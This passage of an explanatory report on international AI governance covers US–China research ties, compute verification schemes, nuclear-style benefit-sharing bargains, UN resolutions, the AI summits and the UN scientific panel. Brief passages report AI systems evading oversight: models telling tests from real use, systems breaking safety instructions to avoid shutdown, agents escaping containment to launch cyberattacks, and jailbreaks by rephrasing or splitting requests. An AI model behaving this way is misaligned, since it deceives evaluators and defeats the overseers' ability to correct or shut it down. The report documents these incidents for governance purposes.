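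*AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), a prize runner-up essay by a recent graduate, argues that joint research on how to govern AI intensified even as official cooperation broke down. One of its main examples is a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University that had held twelve meetings since 2019 and produced a shared glossary of AI terms. Private foundations pay for the dialogue, so it can continue without a government's money or approval. But most of the essay's evidence is meetings, joint statements and the glossary, which reveal much less than joint experiments would.

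The essay also acknowledges that this research seldom reaches American policymakers. Chinese institutions tend to be closer to their government, which gives them more influence but makes some Western researchers wonder whether a Chinese partner's views are independent. China Focus recommends that Chinese institutions publish their methods and accept outside review. That would let foreigners check the results, though it would not show whether the researchers had been free to reach different ones.

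### What security critics fear

RAND supports contact with Chinese AI experts but warns that many safety techniques have other uses. A developer can use RLHF to train a model to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology as easily as to respect freedom and equality. A test of hacking ability can also help a developer train a model to hack. Even research into how models work internally has in a few cases led to more efficient model designs, which are especially valuable to Chinese developers who cannot buy enough advanced chips.

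One reply is that withholding a technique achieves little if it is already public. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published an influential paper on RLHF in 2017, so any competent developer can use it. Chinese researchers would probably also discover most unpublished techniques eventually. RAND accepts that this is partly true, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, particularly if AI progress speeds up. That is a serious reason to protect new techniques when the whole lead may be less than a year, but it gives little reason to avoid discussing ones that are already public.

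RAND also worries that "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". American officials similarly feared that permissive action links might encourage Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at a higher state of readiness, increasing the overall danger. Stafford and colleagues found this kind of risk compensation in their model, where a partial safety improvement can lead a state to use something it had been avoiding.

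Whether the objection holds depends on what the rival would do without help. Chinese companies already release powerful models to the public, so a better safeguard for those models would probably prevent more harm than it caused. A technique that made an AI weapon slightly more reliable could have the opposite effect if the Chinese military had been holding the weapon back as too dangerous.

The Cox affair suggests that meetings between experts also give spies an opportunity. To reduce this risk, RAND favours less technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting. The United States could learn from China about incident reporting, which all three Chinese AI regulations in force in January 2025 required in some form. Bucknall and colleagues similarly rate cooperation on protocols favourably. They differ more clearly from RAND on verification, which they consider suitable for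 cooperation between rivals even though much of it is highly technical.

### Verification that reveals little else

Rivals that promised to develop AI carefully would need a way to check on each other, since in the race model a country that is behind can win by secretly breaking the promise. But an inspector who could see everything in a data centre could also steal the models in it, so researchers have recently looked for ways to confirm one fact about an AI system while hiding almost everything else.

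Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in two. Inspectors have to confirm that a country is using its declared computers as it claims, and that it has no large undeclared ones. From published research and 18 expert interviews, they identify six possible sources of evidence:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that monitor data passing between chips
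- sensors that measure such things as power use
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence gathering

Governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly soon, but their success would depend on how many people knew of a violation and how loyal those people were. The three technical methods could give stronger evidence, but much of the equipment does not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that countries could evade these methods until researchers make substantial progress. Their proposals cover only very large projects, which use thousands of advanced chips for months.

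One way to check a declared training run is to repeat a small part of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how this could work.

1. The developer provides a record of how it trained the model.
2. A data centre that both countries trust repeats a short section of the training.
3. Staff there compare the result with the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, at that point in the record.
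4. The inspecting country learns whether they match, but not what the weights are.

The paper estimates that this could become feasible in one to six years. It is still unclear whether a dishonest developer could fake a record that passes the check.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would sit on a data centre's connections to the outside world and turn the data going in and out into hashes, short codes that act like fingerprints. Changing the data changes the hash, but nobody can feasibly work out the original data from the hash.

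The inspecting country would receive only the hashes. It could later choose some of them at random and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, which would check the data without showing it to the inspectors. Both countries could watch the device's output through optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre-optic cable, so neither would have to trust a chip made by the other.

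Random checks can be powerful even when inspectors look at only a tiny part of the data. If a fraction *p* of the records are false, the chance that *k* checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records gives about a 96% chance of finding a false one, no matter how many records there are in total.

Nobody has yet tested the full device, and the design does not close every hidden route for information to leak out. It also assumes the data centre has no other connection to the outside world, so inspectors would have to guard the building as well.

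Zero-knowledge proofs offer a more mathematical solution. They convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. Ben hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or not, and shows them again. Ana then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

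*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies the idea to AI with a system called ZK-DeepSeek. The operator sends each answer with a proof that a particular model calculated it correctly, without revealing the model's parameters. A regulator could use such proofs to confirm that a company was still running the model that had passed a safety test. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes related proofs for training, including one that confirms a developer added the privacy protection it had declared. These proofs show only that a company ran or trained a model as claimed, not that the model is safe.

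The main obstacle is the time and computing these proofs require. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that researchers have produced them for small models, but that proofs for frontier models take orders of magnitude too much time and computing for commercial use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs less computing but reveals some information about the model. For now, a country that wanted to verify a rival's largest models this way would have to choose between slow, compute-intensive proofs and less secrecy.

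All these methods check computers that inspectors know about. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes hardware that could prove how much computing power a developer had used, or whether it had trained a model on certain kinds of data. But it warns that a race could continue in secret facilities. These would be harder to find if dangerous models needed fewer chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that earlier work on AI agreements does not assess the smallest violation that inspectors can detect.

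Verification could be useful even without a treaty on AI safety. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could check how foreign buyers use advanced chips instead of banning sales to whole countries, since a ban stops harmless work along with military projects. A weather service in a restricted country might then be able to buy chips for storm forecasts. The American government would first have to trust the checks, and the country buying the chips would have to accept them.

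## Atoms for Peace and proposals to share AI's benefits

In the bargain argument, countries accept safety rules in return for a share of AI's benefits. Governments have already tried this kind of exchange with nuclear technology, and researchers have modelled several AI proposals on that attempt.

### How the nuclear bargain worked

In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953), four months after the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device, US President Eisenhower asked the nuclear powers to give uranium from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would promote its use in farming, medicine and electricity generation. The donated uranium could not be used in American or Soviet bombs, so the stockpiles would shrink as the benefits spread.

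In 1956 a conference of 82 states supported a statute for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened the next year. The large shared stockpile never formed, because governments preferred to sell reactors and fuel directly to their partners. But the two tasks remained in the agency's statute, which requires it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes.

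When one organisation both promotes a technology and inspects its use, a state that wants help with a cancer clinic has a reason to admit inspectors. But the organisation may be slow to criticise a technology it promotes. The United States split up its Atomic Energy Commission in 1975 partly for this reason.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made the exchange explicit.

- States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the agency inspect their nuclear material.
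- All members kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and those able to help others develop it promised to do so.
- The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Inspectors compare a state's records of its nuclear material with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect any movement between visits. They report problems to the agency's board, where 13 of the 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the board can refer a case to the UN Security Council but cannot punish anyone itself. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force unless one of its five permanent members vetoes it. Those five are also the states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers.

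### What the bargain delivered

Some of the benefits of Atoms for Peace were real. By 1997, the International Atomic Energy Agency had helped eliminate the tsetse fly, which spreads a deadly cattle disease, from Zanzibar's main island. Workers bred male flies, sterilised them with radiation and released them in large numbers, and the females that mated with them had no offspring.

The agency has also helped hospitals set up radiotherapy, but more than 20 African countries still had no radiotherapy when it launched a new cancer programme in 2022. Members must fund inspections through the agency's regular budget, while technical help depends largely on voluntary contributions. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) notes that some people in poorer countries feel such programmes have fallen short of their aims.

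The safety side of the bargain spread further, and more than 180 states now have agreements that let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 states might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since military alliances, high costs and the threat of sanctions also discouraged states from building bombs.

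In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. The reactor deal predated the IAEA and did not provide for inspections. India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test did not violate it. Supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten controls on their exports.

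Iran signed the treaty but hid part of its nuclear work until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. Wasil and colleagues recount how sanctions led to a 2015 deal in which Iran limited its programme and accepted closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran then began to break its commitments too. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. This kind of bargain therefore depends on the state providing the benefits, as well as the one accepting the rules, to keep its commitments.

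Doctors were already using radioactive materials, and several countries were running nuclear power stations, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. This counts against the claim that safety cooperation must come before shared benefits. But India's 1974 nuclear test supports a weaker claim, that spreading a dual-use technology before anyone can check its use may create a danger that later rules cannot undo.

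### What states could share

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish three things that states or companies could share.

**Resources for building AI** include computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. They could help a country build systems for its own languages and crops. But a country with chips and no engineers gains little, and someone could use the same resources to build a dangerous model.

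**Access to finished systems** saves a country the cost of developing its own. Governments could subsidise access, or companies could charge less in poorer countries. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests a public-private partnership to supply advanced AI to poorer countries, similar to Gavi, which helps them obtain vaccines. Such a partnership would still have to withhold systems too dangerous to distribute.

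**Money** is the most flexible benefit to share, because the recipient can spend it on AI or on something more urgent. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. Governments could also tax AI companies and spend more on foreign aid, but only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

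Some people who favour sharing AI's benefits want to reduce poverty, and others want poorer countries to control their own technology. Leading states may also want allies, customers or support for safety rules. These aims can conflict, because a government seeking influence will prefer to give something it can withdraw, which would not suit a country seeking independence.

American policy proposals illustrate the conflict. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states". The American security think tank CNAS (2025) wanted the US government to support access to AI applications, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing. Such access could improve a hospital in Brazil while still leaving Brazil dependent on American companies.

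### Five proposals for AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes the closest copy of the nuclear system. An International AI Agency would spread the technology and inspect it. The agency would grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes, starting by testing frontier models and gradually moving to inspecting data centres. A separate agreement would let states import the most advanced chips only if they complied with the agency's safeguards. Belfield expects this to take years or decades. Hatz found that most studies of an IAEA for AI also stress its limits, including the IAEA's trouble with enforcement and the speed of AI development.

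O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, each member would regulate its own frontier developers to a common standard. The states that gained most from AI would help the others with subsidised access, computing, training or cash. An international body and fellow members would check compliance, and powerful members would also use their intelligence services. A state that broke the rules could be expelled, which would cut it off from advanced chips and models. O'Keefe acknowledges that the plan works best if private companies do most frontier development, because governments may be reluctant to police their own projects.

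*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes a much more radical proposal, that only one secure facility should be allowed to train models above a certain size. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. Members of the consortium would ban such training runs elsewhere, order cloud companies to block them, and restrict chip exports to states that did not join. The facility would start with narrow scientific systems, extending work such as AlphaFold's, and share its discoveries among all members.

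Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> calculations for training a model. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 20 times that many, so the limit would have stopped anyone outside the consortium from training a model of that size. Members would give up the right to build such systems before they knew whether the consortium would produce anything as useful. Hausenloy and colleagues did not address whether governments would agree to this.

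*International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes a less demanding option, an international safety laboratory modelled partly on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Governments and companies would supply researchers, computers and access to advanced models for joint work on safety. The laboratory would not need inspectors because it would not impose rules. But companies may not share their best models, and researchers who join might have done more good inside those companies.

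*International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews another plan, which would give a Joint AI Safety Laboratory the sole right to build models using more than 10<sup>23</sup> calculations. The laboratory itself could not exceed 250 times that amount.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a conditional treaty, which would let companies and governments continue developing AI under supervision. AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold and test models above it during training. If they judged a model's risk unacceptable, the responsible state would have to pause the model's development. The treaty would need both the United States and China, and would ideally cover military models. But institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, so rivals would have to accept each other's results.

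| Proposal | Who gives what | Who checks | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic agency for AI | The agency promotes research and access; chip-making states supply chips | Agency inspectors | States that control chip exports |
| Chips for Peace | Leading AI states give access, computing, training or cash | An international body, other members and intelligence services | Each state at home; the group by expulsion |
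| Multinational AGI Consortium | The consortium shares its discoveries with members | Cloud companies and member states | Member states, through bans and export controls |
| International safety laboratory (CERN model) | Governments and companies give staff, computers and model access | Nobody, since it sets no rules | Nobody |
| Conditional safety treaty | No fixed benefits, though sharing and trade could attract members | AI safety institutes and accredited auditors | States, by pausing development |

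None of the proposals has a convincing way to enforce rules against the strongest states. Losing access to advanced chips would hurt a small country badly, but it would hurt the United States, whose companies design most of them, much less, and China is building its own chip industry. These two states would therefore have to want the rules for their own safety.

### When a state would join

A state without advanced AI gains by joining an agreement if

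*B* − *C* > *O*,

where *B* is the value of the AI it gets as a member, *C* is the cost of the rules, and *O* is the value of the AI it could get outside.

Suppose a country could get AI services worth $500 million a year by joining an agreement. Inspections and slower adoption would cost it $150 million, leaving $350 million. Outside the agreement, it could get services worth only $200 million, so it joins.

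Then a company releases an open-weight model that does most of what the shared system does. The country can download it without signing anything, so staying out is now worth $400 million. Members can download it too, but it mostly duplicates what they already have, so membership is still worth $500 million before costs. After costs, the country now does better by staying out.

| Situation (invented figures, $ million a year) | Value as a member | Cost of rules | Left after costs | Value outside | Does it join? |
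|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No good open-weight model | 500 | 150 | 350 | 200 | Yes |
| Good open-weight model | 500 | 150 | 350 | 400 | No |
| Good open-weight model and a larger offer | 600 | 150 | 450 | 400 | Yes |
| Good open-weight model and limits on chip sales to outsiders | 500 | 150 | 350 | 300 | Yes |

As the last two rows show, members can win the country back by offering it more or by making it worse off outside the agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a plan of the second kind, in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. In the example, these restrictions get the country to join but leave it $50 million worse off than when it could use the open-weight model freely, so it may resent the agreement and look for ways around it.

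A country must also believe that the benefits will arrive. In the first row, suppose the members might break their promise after the country has paid the $150 million cost of the rules. If they did, the country would have $200 million of outside services minus that cost, or $50 million. It should join only if it thinks the chance of receiving the benefits is better than 50%. The American export order of June 2026, which cut off even close allies, gave countries a reason to lower their estimate of that chance.

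The calculation leaves out the value of a safer world because a small country would get most of that benefit even if it didn't join. This free-riding problem is why an agreement may need to offer rewards that only members receive, even when every country wants its rules to succeed.

Open-weight models already weaken the bargain. Dennis and colleagues report that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 models, hundreds of millions of times in all. If the best open-weight models stay only months behind the frontier, the software members offer will give recipients little more than access a few months earlier. But using the models also requires electricity, computers and engineers, and about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. An offer of infrastructure and training would therefore keep much of its value in the places that need it most.

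### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear fuel runs out, so a supplier keeps some influence over a reactor after selling it. A state with a copy of an AI model, however, can keep using it after leaving an agreement and can easily make more copies. O'Keefe therefore warns against sharing benefits that a state could keep after breaking the rules, such as chips and model weights. Access to a model over the internet is safer for the provider because the provider can end it at any time, but this risk makes it less useful to a country planning a health service around it.

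AI also differs from nuclear material in who owns it. In 1953 the American government owned the country's nuclear material, so Eisenhower could offer some of it to the world. Most advanced AI belongs to private companies, which have shareholders to satisfy. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and reserved anything above the cap for a non-profit, but it dropped the cap in 2025. A government that promised to share AI's benefits would have to buy them, tax them or compel companies to provide them.

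The comparison works best for computing hardware. A state can count chips, and few companies can make the most advanced ones. Belfield notes that each type of equipment controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. The countries where those companies operate therefore have a strong position if they act together. However, chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

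Chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, which most countries can do without. Cutting off a state's chips as punishment could therefore set back the work on shared problems that the agreement was meant to help.

Control over chips may become less useful as developers learn to do more with fewer of them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given standard falls about tenfold every two years, through better algorithms and cheaper hardware. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1 million in four years, which many more organisations could afford. Regulators would have to keep lowering any computing threshold to cover models with the same abilities, and would have many more developers to supervise. Belfield accepts that large improvements in algorithms would greatly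 weaken the case for these institutions.

### Whether the bargain preserves inequality

Critics of the nuclear treaty object that it permanently divides the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. India refused to sign for this reason. The five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons more than half a century after promising to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty's original 25-year term gave the other members some leverage, but in 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely.

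An AI bargain could create a similar division. Poorer countries would promise not to build frontier models, or to build them only under rules written largely by others, while the leading states kept theirs. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) points out that countries already develop and govern AI amid large imbalances of power, and that rivalry between the United States and China affects who receives the benefits. Dennis and colleagues add that a donor could require a recipient country to use only cloud services from the donor's own companies. If the donor later withdrew its help, the recipient could be more vulnerable than before.

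Powerful states can also reject a bargain they consider unequal. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. According to one explanation that Hatz describes, the plan failed because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after each was vulnerable to the other's arsenal and both wanted to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. China would have similar grounds to refuse an AI agreement that preserved an American lead.

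Supporters of a bargain reply that inequality would probably be worse without one. Few countries can afford to train frontier models, so most would give up little by promising not to, and they would receive help they would otherwise lack. O'Keefe expects that the countries that develop advanced AI first will take an outsized share of the gains unless governments redistribute them. O'Keefe also wants recipient countries to decide what they need and to shape the whole agreement from the beginning.

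This reply is convincing for now, but keeping a promise that requires little sacrifice today could require much more later. India could not have built a bomb in 1956, when it acquired the Canadian reactor design, but it could by 1974. If training costs keep falling, many countries may one day be able to build models they promised never to build. An agreement that expired unless renewed would let members renegotiate, but it would give leading states less certainty in return for what they shared. Help with skills and computing would reduce dependence more than subsidised access would, but it would also bring more countries closer to the frontier, which the safety rules are partly meant to prevent.

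### Benefits that need no bargain

States can share some benefits without settling any of this. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting immediately with low-risk help, such as internet infrastructure and AI applications for health, education and farming. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and building cables and mobile phone masts there does not help anyone build a weapon. In 2023, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million to AI programmes for development in Africa without asking the recipients to sign a safety treaty.

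Giving such help unconditionally weakens the bargain, because a state that will receive it anyway has less reason to accept safety rules. Leading states would then have to offer in exchange what outsiders cannot easily get, mainly advanced chips and the most capable models, which are also the riskiest to share.

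## United Nations resolutions and the AI summits

Most governments have promised both safety rules and shared benefits rather than choose between them. They did so in two United Nations resolutions in 2024 and at four AI summits between 2023 and 2026. The UN has also set up a scientific panel on AI and a forum where governments can discuss it. None of the promises is legally binding, so they matter only if they change what governments or companies do.

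### The American and Chinese resolutions

The UN General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a vote, adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024. The United States led the resolution and 123 countries, including China, co-sponsored it, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The resolution links AI to the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims that UN members set in 2015 for 2030, such as ending extreme poverty and improving health.

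In the American-led text, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), member states agreed that such systems could speed up progress towards all 17 Sustainable Development Goals. They also agreed that AI without adequate safeguards could hold that progress back, widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and make accidents and attacks more likely.

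The positive half of this claim is partly true by definition. The resolution defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems as civilian ones that are, among other things, reliable, ethical, explainable and "sustainable development oriented". A system designed to serve development will tend to help it. The definition also excludes some systems that would help. A flood model that gives accurate but unexplainable warnings would not meet it, though those warnings could save lives.

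The resolution does little to support the precondition claim. Governments agreed to encourage AI investment for development "while simultaneously promoting" safe systems, without putting either aim first. The American representative also told the Assembly that AI was already helping diagnose disease earlier and predict floods and hurricanes, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*.

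Member states encouraged one another to develop tests that work across borders, let users report faults after a system's release, and invest in safeguards, all of which would help with assurance. They also called for funding, training and technology for poorer countries. But they agreed to transfer technology only "on mutually agreed terms", so a company or government that owns it can refuse.

China led a second resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024 with American support and more than 140 sponsors. It is mainly about giving developing countries the skills, infrastructure and institutions to use AI and build their own. Its proposals include training courses, joint research laboratories and help with national AI strategies. Member states repeated that AI should be safe, secure and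 trustworthy, but they did not list tests or safeguards as they had in the American resolution.

They also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, contrasted this with an American proposal, announced ten days earlier, to restrict investment in Chinese AI and computer chips. The United States had accepted the wording but went ahead with the restrictions, which took effect in January 2025. The two governments could agree on the phrase because it did not oblige either to change its policy.

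The American resolution addresses safety, and the Chinese one addresses sharing the benefits. Together they resemble the two sides of the bargain argument, but neither is conditional on the other. A country can accept training without following any safety rule, or follow the rules without receiving anything.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The summits began with the dangers of frontier models and moved towards wider use of AI.

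| Summit | Who signed the main statement | Who held back | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Neither leading AI power | Severe risks from frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers from 27 countries and the EU | China | Safety, innovation and inclusion together |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain | Access, sustainability and AI in the public interest |
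| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Neither leading AI power | Practical uses and wider access |

Governments at Bletchley Park named misuse, loss of control and cyberattack as particular risks of the most advanced AI, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The governments also acknowledged effects on human rights, fairness and privacy. On the summit's second day, ten countries and the European Union agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release. China was not part of the agreement because Britain had limited the session to a smaller group of mostly allied governments.

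In Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU treated safety, innovation and inclusion as connected aims. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement, for reasons that remain unclear. The most specific promise came from 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI. Each agreed to publish a plan before the next summit explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models from reaching that level.

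France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and the summit's statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign it for different reasons. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. Kratsios later described Vance's speech as an attempt to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

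India held the AI Impact Summit a year later. Its declaration was voluntary and promoted shared collections of useful AI applications and safety tools. Kratsios approved of the move from "safety" to "action" to "impact" in the summits' names, but he suspected the change was mostly cosmetic. He thought many international meetings still had "a general atmosphere of fear".

The number of signatories nearly tripled between Bletchley Park and New Delhi, while the statements became less specific about dangerous models. These changes are probably connected. The United States already wanted other countries to use more AI, so it could endorse a declaration about access without changing its policy. A declaration that restricted the release of models would have been much harder for it to accept.

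American pressure only partly explains the change. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the second safety report that in India and other developing countries, safety is closely tied to inclusion and to whether institutions are ready. A country whose hospitals have no AI may reasonably spend less of a summit on the risks of the most advanced models.

### How the International AI Safety Report is written

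The governments at Bletchley Park also asked for a scientific assessment of advanced AI, so they could base later decisions on the same evidence. Yoshua Bengio chairs the assessment, which has more than 30 writers.

1. The writers summarise published research on what AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them.
2. Outside specialists review the early drafts.
3. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations reviews the combined draft, along with senior researchers, companies and civil society groups.
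4. The writers decide which comments to accept.

Governments can therefore comment on the report but cannot veto a finding. They do approve the summaries of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), line by line. The AI report's writers can work faster and more freely, but governments can more easily ignore conclusions they never approved. The United States supported the first edition, published in January 2025, but declined to support the second. China nominated an expert for both.

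The second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026 and covers research published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues found that evidence for several risks had grown. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software. Models also distinguished tests from real use more often than before.

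Risk management had also improved, but most of it remained voluntary. Attackers found it harder to get harmful answers from models, though they could still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption, so people must manage the risks if AI is to reach its full potential. This is a version of the assurance argument, but it makes managing risks a condition only for AI's full potential. They also write that doctors, scientists and teachers are already using AI to good effect, which would be impossible if safety cooperation had to come before any benefit.

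AI advances so quickly that an annual report is hard to keep current. The second edition found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Five months later, the UN's scientific panel cited a study in which the length of such tasks doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, agents would be completing tasks of one and a half to four hours within a year, but by late 2026 leading models were often finishing tasks that take a person a day or more.

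Bengio and colleagues had also concluded in their report that AI systems did not yet have the abilities to escape human control permanently. In September 2026, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* described agents from leading companies that had recently broken out of their containment and launched cyberattacks. The report's definition of losing control is stricter, since it requires that nobody have a clear way to regain it. But governments that relied on the report alone would not have known about these incidents.

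### The UN's scientific panel

The summits left out much of the world. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) cites UN figures showing that 118 countries had taken no part in any influential international effort to govern AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly tried to correct this with resolution 79/325, which created a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state.

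Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. Its members come from every region, including two each from the United States and China, and serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which opposed the panel, and Paraguay voted against.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after only a few months' work. It found that AI's abilities were improving faster than people's ability to measure or govern them. Nobody can guarantee scientifically that an AI agent will follow its instructions, and in laboratory tests some systems have broken safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

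The panel's findings on inequality are more directly relevant to global challenges. It found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so they depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt. This supports the assurance argument.

But the panel also found that access to AI brings little benefit without the skills, data and institutions to use it. A rural clinic with a well-tested diagnostic system still needs a hospital that can treat the patients it diagnoses. For many countries, a safety agreement would therefore remove only one obstacle to benefiting from AI, and perhaps not the largest.

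The panel and the *International AI Safety Report* agree on a good deal, but they are not independent sources. Bengio leads both, and at least two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the safety report. Both avoid recommending policies. Tanner and colleagues report that the panel's chairs thought recommendations would politicise its evidence. Omitting recommendations makes it easier for rival governments to accept the findings, but leaves them free to draw opposite conclusions.

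### The Geneva dialogue

Governments discussed the panel's report at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Attendance figures vary. The organisers' summary gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 4,200 from over 170. Two other large technology conferences took place in Geneva that week, which may explain some of the difference.

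The dialogue's two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, saw agreement emerging on four points, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

- AI can help with development if countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries benefit.
- Governments must protect human rights, and especially children, at every stage of a system's life.
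- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

These are the chairs' observations, not commitments that governments signed. Few governments would dispute them, and the observations do not require any state to test a model or pay for a computer.

The United States had opposed the dialogue from the start. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes US objections at the Security Council in September 2025, the day before the launch. The United States still attended the dialogue in Geneva, but sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, instead of a senior official. Richardson (2026), who was there, recounts in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* that Strickland spoke about the benefits of widespread, responsible adoption and governments' role in earning public trust. Strickland also wanted companies to help shape standards, since they often understand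 AI better than governments do.

Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported in June that a State Department official rejected global standards but was open to working with others on harms that AI is already causing. This cooperation could cover harms such as fraud or cyberattacks without giving the UN any authority over American companies.

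UN Secretary-General António Guterres's priorities in Geneva were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD. The dialogue has little time to achieve them because the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. The scientific panel has a three-year mandate.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

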